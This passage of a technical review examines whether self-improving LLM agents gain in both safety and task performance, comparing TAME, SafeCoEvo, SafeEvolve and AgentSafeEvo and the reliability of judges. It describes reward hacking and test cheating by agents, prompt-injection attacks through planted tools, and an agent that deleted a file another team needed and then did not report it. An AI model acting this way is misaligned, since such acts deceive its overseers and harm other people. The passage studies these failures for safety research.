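The theory compares the trained model with a fixed starting version, but a self-improving agent might use its latest version as the new starting point for each round of training. Ten such rounds would have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. With $\beta = 1$ and the same invented success rates, one round would raise the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 6.6%, while ten rounds would raise it to 51%. To limit the total drift, developers would have to keep measuring each new version against the original model.

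## Do both scores rise in the reported experiments?

A joint gain is possible in theory, and most of the methods described so far are claimed to achieve one. But the claims use different baselines, and some would fail under a stricter one. The table applies all three meanings of joint gain to each method. It also separates methods that learn only from harmless tasks from those that receive safety scores while they learn, because this difference predicts the results better than the type of method does.

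| Method | Learns from | Over rival methods | Over the plain agent | Over its own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Harmless tasks | – | In some domains | No |
| TAME | Harmless tasks | In some domains | In 6 of 8 cases | Not in at least 7 of 8 cases |
| SHE | Safety feedback | Over some | Yes | Probably |
| SafeCoEvo | Safety feedback | Yes, under attack | Yes | Yes, under attack |
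| SafeEvolve | Safety feedback | On some tests | Mostly, for one of two models | Mostly, for one of two models |
| AgentSafeEvo | Safety feedback | On most tests | Yes | Yes |
| AgentBreeder | Safety feedback | Unclear | Safety only | Safety only |

TAME here means the later version. ReasoningBank is the baseline that TAME is meant to beat, so it has no entry under rival methods. For SafeEvolve, AgentSafeEvo and AgentBreeder, the original model or design is both the plain agent and the starting point.

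### How Trust-Memevo follows an agent as it learns

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called Trust-Memevo to track trustworthiness while an agent learns from harmless work. Each domain has an evolution set, from which the agent learns, and a separate trustworthiness set. In science, the agent answers 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and then 400 harder ones from GPQA. In mathematics, it attempts 1,000 school problems from GSM8K, 1,000 competition problems from MATH, and 150 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. In tool use, it attempts 500 TaskBench tasks that combine several software tools. The later version of the benchmark adds coding.

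The agent keeps its memory as it moves between datasets within a domain. It takes the trustworthiness test before it has stored anything and again after each dataset, with its memory bank frozen during each test. The test has 946 cases for science, 700 for mathematics and 298 for tool use, many from existing collections such as TrustLLM and TruthfulQA. The cases stay the same, so harder questions cannot explain a fall in the score.

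Trust-Memevo can show whether trustworthiness rises from the agent's own starting point, but not whether task performance does. The agent goes through each evolution set only once, and the sets get harder, so a lower score on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro does not mean that the agent got worse at science. The closest substitute is to compare the learning agent with a plain agent on the same questions.

### TAME against the plain agent and against itself

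Cheng and colleagues tested TAME with two backbone models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, in eight combinations of model and domain. TAME's most impressive task result is on AIME, where GPT-5.2 solved 110 of 150 problems (0.733), compared with 88 (0.587) under ReasoningBank. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large in a single comparison.

By the end of learning, TAME beat the plain agent on both task performance and trustworthiness in six of the eight combinations. In tool use with GPT-5.2, it beat the plain agent on neither.

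Compared with its own starting point, however, TAME's trustworthiness score fell during learning in six of the eight combinations, stayed level in one and rose in one. ReasoningBank's score fell in all eight. On the science cases, GPT-5.2 scored 0.607 as a plain agent, 0.817 under TAME with an empty memory bank, and 0.807 under TAME at the end of learning. Learning therefore reduced TAME's lead over the plain agent from 21 points to 20, just as it reduced the early lead of the invented Method A.

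Privacy accounts for much of the initial jump. The February version of the TAME paper gives the plain agent the same overall score, 0.607, and breaks it down by dimension. Plain GPT-5.2 handled only 12.0% of the privacy cases acceptably, compared with 74.7% under both ReasoningBank and TAME with an empty memory bank. Neither method had any lessons yet, so the difference probably came from their instructions. If so, a developer could get most of the benefit from a better prompt without any memory.

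ReasoningBank follows the same course in February's science results for GPT-5.2. It began at 0.813, far above the plain agent, and ended at 0.783.

TAME does seem to lose less truthfulness than its rivals. The later version reports truthfulness separately for science, mathematics and coding, which gives six combinations of model and domain. Across these, truthfulness fell by an average of 0.9 points under TAME and 6.2 points under ReasoningBank. Adding a safety reminder to ReasoningBank's prompt did not help (the average fall was 6.6 points), and adding a guard helped a little (4.7 points). The largest single loss was in coding, where Qwen3-32B with ReasoningBank fell from 0.867 to 0.650. In the same test, TAME started and ended at 0.733, though the plain agent scored 0.800.

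### How much of this could be chance

A score based on a limited number of cases would come out slightly differently with another sample of cases. If the true share of acceptable responses is $p$ and there are $n$ cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 946$, the standard error of a score is about 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two scores from separate samples, it is about 1.8 points. GPT-5.2's fall from 0.817 to 0.807, or about nine cases, is smaller than either.

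The two scores come from the same 946 cases, though, so a paired comparison may be more precise. Its precision depends on how many cases changed. If 30 cases went from acceptable to unacceptable and 21 went the other way, the standard error of the net change is roughly $\sqrt{30+21} \approx 7$ cases, or 0.75 points. If 100 cases got worse and 91 got better, it is about 14 cases, or 1.5 points. The one-point fall could be chance in either example, but a two-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance in the first.

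The consistency across domains is better evidence than any single fall. If rises and falls were equally likely, ReasoningBank's score would fall in all eight combinations only 0.4% of the time. TAME's score would fall in at least six of seven about 6% of the time, leaving out the combination where it did not change. Both calculations overstate the evidence somewhat because the two models face the same test cases, so their results are not independent. ReasoningBank almost certainly made the agents less trustworthy on these tests. TAME probably did too, by a smaller amount, and there is no sign that learning made its agents more trustworthy in general.

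Tuning may also have inflated TAME's task scores. Cheng and colleagues tried seven similarity thresholds for Qwen3-32B in science and adopted the one with the highest accuracy, 81.6%. The other six averaged 79.2%. If they chose the threshold on the same questions used for the main results, part of TAME's lead over the plain agent comes from picking the best of seven runs.

### The February results

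The February version of TAME, which has two memory banks, claims "joint improvement" in trustworthiness and task performance. It was tested in three domains with the same two models. When scores are averaged across the datasets in each domain, TAME beat the plain agent on both measures in four of the six combinations of model and domain. Both exceptions were in tool use. With TAME, Qwen3-32B was more trustworthy than the plain agent (0.754 against 0.642) but completed fewer tasks (0.518 against 0.568), and GPT-5.2 did worse on both measures. Compared with TAME's own starting point, trustworthiness rose in three combinations and fell in the other three.

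The largest losses were in tool use, the domain closest to what agents do in practice. ReasoningBank's trustworthiness score fell from 0.733 to 0.583 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.673 to 0.575 with Qwen3-32B. TAME's fell from 0.818 to 0.727 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.785 to 0.754 with Qwen3-32B. With 298 cases, a nine-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

In February, Cheng and colleagues reported little misevolution in mathematics. ReasoningBank's score there with Qwen3-32B only moved from 0.348 to 0.349. The later version shows a decline under ReasoningBank with both models. It also gives the plain Qwen3-32B agent a mathematics score of 0.586, compared with 0.284 in February, so the tests or the scoring must have changed considerably. The February scores may have been stable partly because they had little room to fall. The plain agents passed under 3% of February's robustness cases in mathematics,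 and no memory method passed more than 13%.

The February numbers also contain apparent errors. The plain Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 agents have identical mathematics scores on four of the five dimensions, which is very unlikely for two different models. In science, ReasoningBank's overall score with Qwen3-32B is 0.579, which can't be an average of its five dimension scores because the lowest of them is 0.594. For this reason, the later results deserve more weight, even though they make a weaker case for TAME.

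With that caution, the February version has the most complete results on how simple safety measures affect task performance. Adding a reminder to ReasoningBank's prompt lowered its task score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and adding a guard lowered it in 10 of 12. The largest drop was in GPT-5.2's accuracy on MATH, which fell from 0.879 to 0.680 with the reminder. But the guard raised the final trustworthiness score in all six combinations. With GPT-5.2 in science, it raised the score to 0.852, above TAME's 0.788. A developer who cares mainly about trustworthiness might reasonably have preferred the guard there, even though it scored 0.631 on GPQA and TAME scored 0.702.

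### Learning with safety feedback

The remaining methods learn from task results and from feedback, given after a task or a round of practice, on whether the agent behaved safely. These experiments differ from the ones that revealed misevolution because the system gets direct information about the quality that researchers later test. If both scores rise, that shows safety feedback works, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that learning from harmless tasks alone tends to erode safety.

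Harmless tasks alone can raise both scores in unusual conditions, as they did for Cho and colleagues' Math-7B model, which was very unsafe to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues ran SafeCoEvo with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a stream of 1,024 tasks. Of these, 404 came from Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and 620 came from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which pairs an ordinary task with a tool that an attacker has planted. They also ran a static version with the same initial instructions and guard but no learning. The static run provides both scores at the agent's starting point on the same tasks, a baseline that Trust-Memevo lacks.

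Across the whole stream, learning cut unsafe outcomes from 28.4% to 14.0% and raised task success from 43.8% to 76.1%.

| | ASB: unsafe | ASB: task success | Agent-SafetyBench: unsafe | Agent-SafetyBench: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 95.2% | 2.1% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Plain agent with a fixed guard | 30.9% | 0.2% | 24.1% | 67.6% |
| SHE | 13.0% | 63.9% | 40.7% | 64.3% |
| SafeCoEvo, static | 25.2% | 28.4% | 33.4% | 67.4% |
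| SafeCoEvo | 5.7% | 80.7% | 26.9% | 69.2% |

About 98% of the gain in task success comes from ASB. On Agent-SafetyBench, learning added less than two percentage points, or about seven tasks out of 404, which could easily be chance. A fixed guard did about as well as SafeCoEvo there, with slightly fewer unsafe outcomes and slightly lower task success.

Blocking attacks may contribute to SafeCoEvo's higher task success, since an agent that obeys a planted tool usually neglects the user's task. But the fixed guard's results show that blocking alone was not enough. The guard prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes on ASB, yet the agent completed only about one task in 620. After the guard stopped it, the agent did not find another way to finish the task.

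On ASB, the share of tasks that ended both safely and successfully rose from 27.9% to 76.7%, mostly because the agent completed more of the tasks on which it avoided the attack. The static agent stayed safe on 74.8% of tasks and completed 37% of those. After learning, it stayed safe on 94.3% and completed 81% of those. If only the safety rate had improved, the share of tasks that were both safe and successful would have reached about 35%. By this estimate, avoiding more attacks explains roughly 15% of the gain, or about a third if the change in completion rate is applied first.

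That skill is useful but narrow. It fits *SafeEvolve*'s finding that agents often lose task performance by recovering badly after they notice a danger. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the agent's performance on ASB's tasks without a planted tool, so we cannot tell whether it became more capable in general or only better at working around this kind of attack.

SafeCoEvo's agent did most of its learning early. With written lessons alone and no retraining of the guard, it completed 76.2% of the first 512 tasks and about 74% of the remaining 512, while its unsafe outcomes fell from 19.0% to about 17%. The static form did slightly worse in the second half, so the later tasks were probably a little harder. SHE learned more slowly but kept improving, with unsafe outcomes falling from 28.8% to about 19% and task success rising from 58.7% to about 69%. SHE normally practises the same tasks repeatedly,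 so these figures from a single pass may understate what it can do.

### SafeCoEvo on new tasks

Cheng and colleagues then stopped all learning and tested the system on 300 new tasks, including 200 from ASB in four scenarios that the agent had never seen. Overall, the static version had unsafe outcomes on 19.0% of tasks and completed 25.7%, while the version that had learned had unsafe outcomes on 7.7% and completed 81.3%.

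The results differ between benchmarks even more than before. On ASB, task success rose from 2% to 88%, and none of the 200 tasks ended unsafely, though the true unsafe rate could be as high as 1.5%. On the 100 Agent-SafetyBench tasks, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% after learning, and task success fell from 73% to 68%. A second round of guard training returned unsafe outcomes to 17% and raised task success to 72%. Differences of five or six tasks may be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that the agent became safer or more useful on this benchmark.

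The effect of retraining the guard also shrank on new tasks. On the 200 validation tasks, the best of 15 training rounds cut unsafe outcomes from 18.5% to 6.6%. On the 300 new tasks, the first round of guard training left the unsafe rate unchanged at 7.7% and raised task success by only 1.3 points. Choosing the best round on the validation tasks probably made the improvement look larger than it was.

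On two benchmarks that SafeCoEvo had not learned on, it had little advantage over a fixed guard that never learns. Cheng and colleagues took tasks from AgentDojo and AgentHarm that an earlier DeepSeek model had failed. On AgentDojo, SafeCoEvo, SHE and the fixed guard each had no unsafe outcomes and succeeded on 28.3% of tasks. On AgentHarm, SafeCoEvo was correct in 48.2% of cases, compared with 45.3% for both SHE and the static form and 44.5% for the fixed guard.

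The task gain also depends heavily on which guard the system uses. With written lessons and its usual guard, the agent completed 80.0% of the 300 new tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the guard with another model, SingGuard, the agent was about equally safe but completed only 49.3%. That was still far above the 26.0% it completed with SingGuard and no lessons.

### SafeEvolve and the two extra tasks

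*SafeEvolve* reports that Qwen3.5-4B became both safer and more useful on AgentDojo. The success rate of attacks fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, while success on tasks without an attack rose from 59.79% to 61.86%, or from 58 to 60 tasks out of 97. Both task success rates have a standard error of about five points, so two extra tasks are no evidence that the model became more useful. They do support the weaker but still valuable suggestion that the safety training caused no large loss on tasks without an attack.

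Other measures for the same model got worse. Its task success under attack fell from 60.0% to 56.8%. On AgentHarm, which has harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, the model's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 29.0% to 83.8%, but its score on the harmless ones fell from 83.1 to 71.3. Together, these results look more like a favourable trade-off than a gain in both performance and trustworthiness.

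The evidence for a gain on both scores is much stronger for an older model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AgentDojo, the number of tasks it completed without attacks rose from 43 to 59, and the success rate of attacks fell from 13.4% to 2.4%. On AgentHarm, its score for complying with harmful requests fell from 35.0 to 15.5, and its score on harmless tasks rose from 43.6 to 63.4. Its only clear setback was on AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments, where its task success under attack fell from 21.4% to 15.1%. This model started out weaker and less resistant to attacks, so it was probably further from the Pareto frontier and had more room to improve on both scores.

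*SafeEvolve* also tested the improved skills without training the model's weights. For Qwen3.5-4B, this simpler version arguably gave the better result.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | New skills only | New skills and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | 58 of 97 | 63 of 97 | 60 of 97 |
| AgentDojo: task success under attack | 60.0% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
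| AgentHarm: harmful score (lower is better) | 56.5 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks | 83.1 | 77.5 | 71.3 |

The skills alone delivered most of the safety gain. Training reduced harmful compliance a little further, but the model did worse on all three utility measures than with the skills alone. Training helped the older model much more, raising the number of clean AgentDojo tasks it completed from 48 with the skills alone to 59, at a similar level of resistance to attacks. Whether the weights need training may depend on how well a model can already follow written guidance.

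### AgentBreeder and AgentSafeEvo

AgentBreeder's search over scaffolds clearly improved safety but may not have improved capability. On reading comprehension, its new scaffold scored 21 points higher on safety than the human-written Quality-Diversity scaffold and one point higher on capability. Given the error margins, the one-point difference is too small to show that the new scaffold is more capable.

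The best evidence for a joint gain over the starting point comes from AgentSafeEvo. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against a model that kept writing harder tasks, then measured its ability on separate, attack-free benchmarks, which helps distinguish general competence from skill at resisting attacks. They ran each test three times.

| Qwen3-8B | Original | Fixed task writer | AgentSafeEvo |
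|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo: task success under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld: planning in a simulated home | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop: combining several tools | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| BFCL-V3: calling functions correctly | 66.1% | 66.7% | 66.0% |

The gains in planning and in combining tools are several times larger than the variation between runs, and function calling stayed about the same. Safety improved on every benchmark that Wang and colleagues used. On AgentHarm, the harm score fell from 50.4 to 6.5. They did not report how the trained model handled that benchmark's harmless tasks, so some of this improvement could come from over-refusal. Blanket refusal is unlikely to explain the rest of the safety gains, because task success under attack rose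 on AgentDojo.

These results show that an agent can improve on both scores when it practises on both harmless tasks and attacks, though they come from only one fairly small model. An agent that learns only from whatever its users happen to ask would need another way to learn about danger.

Even here, the most useful version was not the safest. AgentSafeEvo normally gives extra weight to tasks with varying results when updating both the trained model and the task writer. When Wang and colleagues applied this weighting only to the task writer, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, to 14.1%, but the ALFWorld score was 29.1%, no better than the original model's. The original model had room to improve on both scores at once, but choosing between two good versions of the trained model still meant giving up some safety for ability, or the reverse.

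The trained model also remained vulnerable to an opponent that had adapted to it. Wang and colleagues had the final task writer create new tasks from 100 starting points kept out of training. These tasks induced unsafe behaviour from the original model in 92.6% of cases and from the trained model in 49.8%. The much lower rates on public benchmarks come from attacks that do not adapt to the agent's defences.

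## Can the safety judge stay reliable as the agent keeps learning?

AgentSafeEvo's gains depended on a judge model that scored every attempt for safety and usefulness. The other methods that report joint gains also need a judge of success or safety, which in experiments often has information that a deployed agent would lack. Learning also changes the agent's behaviour, so a judge that was accurate at first may later misjudge some of what the agent does.

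### Where the verdicts come from

| Method | Verdict on task success | Verdict on safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A language model that does not know the answer | None |
| TAME | A correct right-or-wrong signal | Only the evaluator's own trust notes |
| SafeCoEvo | The benchmark's official feedback | The benchmark's official feedback |
| SafeEvolve | Rule-based checks | Rule-based checks |
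| AgentSafeEvo | A judge model | A judge model |

In the TAME experiments, Cheng and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right, but not what the right answer was or where the agent had gone wrong. They wanted to know whether misevolution could occur even with accurate feedback on task success, and it did. Inaccurate feedback could make misevolution worse, depending on the kind of error.

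Suppose TAME's evaluator assigns credit and blame evenly, so that the estimate of a memory's usefulness settles at its apparent success rate. Suppose also that one memory leads to success 90% of the time and another 60%. If a random 20% of verdicts are wrong, the apparent rates are 74% and 56%. The better memory still ranks higher, but the agent needs more tasks to tell the two apart.

Errors that favour one lesson are more harmful. Suppose the shopping agent's habit of skipping the order-review page leads to a correct purchase 60% of the time. If half of the mistakes go unnoticed because customers give a rating before opening the parcel, the habit appears to succeed 80% of the time. A careful lesson that succeeds 75% of the time and whose failures are all visible would rank lower. More feedback of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong ranking.

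SafeCoEvo needs more detailed feedback than TAME because Cheng and colleagues also retrain its guard on individual events, such as a single tool call. In a real deployment, someone would have to identify which of many events was dangerous. People may discover some harms, such as a leaked address, months later or never. When the guard blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so a false alarm can look like a success.

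Feedback that misses dangers would also make the guard more permissive. With the corrected reward values suggested earlier, the guard earns the most reward by flagging an event when the probability of danger exceeds one third. If the feedback records only half of the dangerous events as dangerous, a guard that learns from it will flag an event only when the true probability exceeds two thirds.

### Feedback from users and from the agent

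Users can usually tell whether they got what they asked for, so they can usefully judge task success and over-refusal, but they are much less reliable judges of safety. Someone who asks for malware will approve of an agent that provides it, and the simulated refund agent collapsed after a customer rewarded an unjustified refund. Users also rarely see the steps an agent took or the effect on other people.

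Human reviewers could supply the missing verdicts, but random checks find rare failures slowly. If 50 of an agent's 10,000 tasks end unsafely, a reviewer who reads 100 tasks at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 50. Reviewers would do better to focus on risky actions, such as payments and deletions, but they would then miss dangers nobody had thought to list.

The cheapest option is to let a language model judge the agent's work, as ReasoningBank does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank on shopping tasks and published some of the verdicts in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. One verdict appears to be wrong. A user asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent reports $365.42, and the verdict is "succeed" because this matches the total on the web page. But another example in the same paper shows that the customer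 placed that order in May 2023.

The judge checked that the amount matched the page but not that the order matched the question. An agent that learned from this verdict would store its approach as a successful strategy. A model that judges its own work may well overlook the same detail twice.

ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena despite such mistakes, so self-judgment can still be useful. A memory can improve average task performance even if some of its lessons are wrong. Mistakes about safety are harder to tolerate, because wrongly approving one dangerous shortcut can affect many later tasks.

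### Raising the score without solving the problem

A judge can also fail because the agent satisfies it without doing what its designers wanted. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI recalls a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run right instead.

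A self-improving agent may have more ways to exploit this gap because it can change its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that does this, keeps an archive of the agents it generates and builds on many of them in parallel (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system's goal was to reduce how often an agent claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. One version of the agent scored highly on the researchers' checks without solving the problem, while another made some genuine progress.

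This case is directly relevant to claims that performance and trustworthiness can improve together, because the score was supposed to measure a form of honesty. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the agent had become more trustworthy. The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, and this kind of failure was more frequent when the agent could see the code. Developers should therefore keep an agent from seeing or editing the code used to evaluate it, but they still need to inspect what it does.

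Ordinary agents also cheat on tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

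It is less clear how quickly training on an imperfect score makes cheating more common. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which models learned to exploit a flawed test very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of cheating grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Such slow growth would give developers some time to notice the cheating. But these runs changed a model's weights gradually, whereas an agent with a memory can store a shortcut after one success and retrieve it on the next task.

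Model judges are fairly good at catching obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared a language-model judge with hidden tests and with a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Less obvious cheating is harder to rule out. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched agents' records with an automated tool, human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

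Misevolution produces many of these less obvious cases. A refund or a skipped confirmation may be reasonable in one situation and wrong in another, so a judge needs context to classify it correctly.

Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can let unsafe lessons through if the agent can keep resubmitting them. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of unsafe lessons, and the agent keeps submitting new, still unsafe versions of a rejected lesson. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one of 20 versions is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The memory bank is then much less safe than the judge's 5% error rate suggests, even though the judge is as accurate on the last version as on the first. Tang and colleagues' gate limits this risk by allowing only one revision of each lesson. Developers using other judges could set a similar limit and treat repeated rejections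 as a warning sign.

### Whether agents act on written advice

Even a perfect judge protects an agent only if its verdicts change what the agent does. TAME's trust notes and SafeCoEvo's lessons are both written advice in the prompt, which an agent may not use. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use such advice by altering their memories and measuring whether their performance changed. This study, which is separate from the one on execution bias, covers 13 backbone models, nine environments and four memory methods, including Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank.

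The researchers shuffled the steps in the full records of earlier attempts or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the short lessons drawn from those attempts, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols.

Agents usually depended on the records but not on the content of the lessons. In one test, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks. Replacing one set of relevant records with unrelated ones reduced success to 47.8%. Replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols reduced it only to 77.6%, or one fewer task.

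ReasoningBank is a useful test because it gives the agent lessons without records. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped. Some of a memory's benefit may therefore come from having a block of text in the prompt, regardless of its content.

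Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Larger Qwen3 models completed more tasks, but models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters were all much less sensitive to changes in the lessons than to changes in the records. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed broadly the same pattern.

Despite these results, agents do sometimes follow lessons. The published example of a corrupted lesson keeps most of its words, so an agent could easily follow it. Average success rates can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In one case, the agent quoted a lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible, so it answered without checking them and failed. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half of these failures came from jumping to conclusions, which includes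 skipping checks.

The study also makes it more plausible that the text introducing the lessons, and not only the lessons, makes agents less safe. If so, screening the lessons would leave part of the risk in place.

Agents may make equally little use of written safety advice. TAME's trust notes made almost no difference in the ablation, as we would expect if the agent mostly ignored them. SafeCoEvo's lessons probably had more influence, because its static version also had written instructions but completed far fewer tasks. Neither experiment replaced the advice with irrelevant text of the same kind, so we can't tell how much the content mattered.

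Zhao and colleagues recommend making lessons more specific and giving them to the agent when it needs them, instead of placing them at the start of every prompt. Developers should use code instead of advice to enforce rules that an agent must never break, such as a payment limit. EvoSafeHarness used code to block the unwanted share sale.

### Stronger models as judges and as agents

A stronger model should be able to judge harder cases, but the agent it judges may also be stronger. The judge can also be misled if it sees only the agent's written account of its work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls for ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. A judge that can inspect files, payments and tool records has evidence that does not depend on the agent's account.

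If developers replace the judge with a better, stricter one, an agent's safety score may fall even though its behaviour has not changed. They would need to run both judges on the same saved tasks to tell a change in the agent from a change in the standard.

There is good evidence that some newer models are more trustworthy as agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in browsing and workplace tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The two highest rates below come from Fakti.bg's report on the tracker, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

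| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A judge that checked only free space would have recorded a success.

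The range is wide enough to matter when choosing a backbone model. A recent release also doesn't seem to guarantee good behaviour, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out within a week of each other and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Even a low cheating rate still leaves a risk for an agent that learns. An agent with a 0.8% rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar opportunities, assuming they are independent. If the judge rewards that attempt, the agent may store it and use it again.

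The tracker does not show how a model's cheating rate would change with experience. Gray Swan tested the models as released, not before and after a period of self-improvement, and they differ in size, training data and safety training. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is evidence that developers can make successive models safer, but it reflects work that OpenAI did between releases, which a deployed agent learning from its own tasks does not repeat.

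Suppose agent A cheats on 1% of tasks when new and 12% after completing 500 tasks, while agent B goes from 20% to 10%. A comparison of the new agents would favour A by a wide margin, but after 500 tasks A cheats slightly more often than B. To detect such changes, researchers would have to run Gray Swan's scenarios on the same agent at several points in its learning, with its memory frozen during each test, as Trust-Memevo does.

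### Safety after a repair

Few experiments follow an agent long enough to see whether a correction lasts. In their October 2026 survey of 683 papers from security, machine learning, language processing and related fields, Chen and colleagues found that research concentrates on what enters an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves, and how to contain a failure. They found little evidence on the later stages of repairing everything a bad memory has influenced and retesting safety once the agent resumes learning.

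The first stage is difficult because a lesson can spread. Before anyone notices the shopping agent's lesson about skipping the order-review page, the agent may have built it into a checkout tool, summarized it in a broader lesson about speed, and shared it with another agent. Deleting the original entry would leave all three copies in use. To find such copies, developers need a record of what each stored item came from.

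Chen and colleagues point out that showing a successful repair takes more evidence than showing a successful attack. One harmful purchase proves that the lesson is dangerous. To show that a repair worked, developers have to check the places where the lesson, or anything derived from it, could still affect a decision. A low attack success rate isn't enough, because a guard may be blocking the harmful action while its cause remains in memory.

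The second stage matters because the conditions that produced the lesson may still exist. If customers still give higher ratings for faster purchases, the agent could learn to skip the review page again even after developers have removed every trace of the old lesson. A proper test would remove the lesson, have the agent complete several hundred more harmless tasks under the same feedback, and then repeat the original safety tests. It should also include an identical agent without the repair, because otherwise a good result might only mean that the later tasks gave the agent no reason to learn the shortcut.
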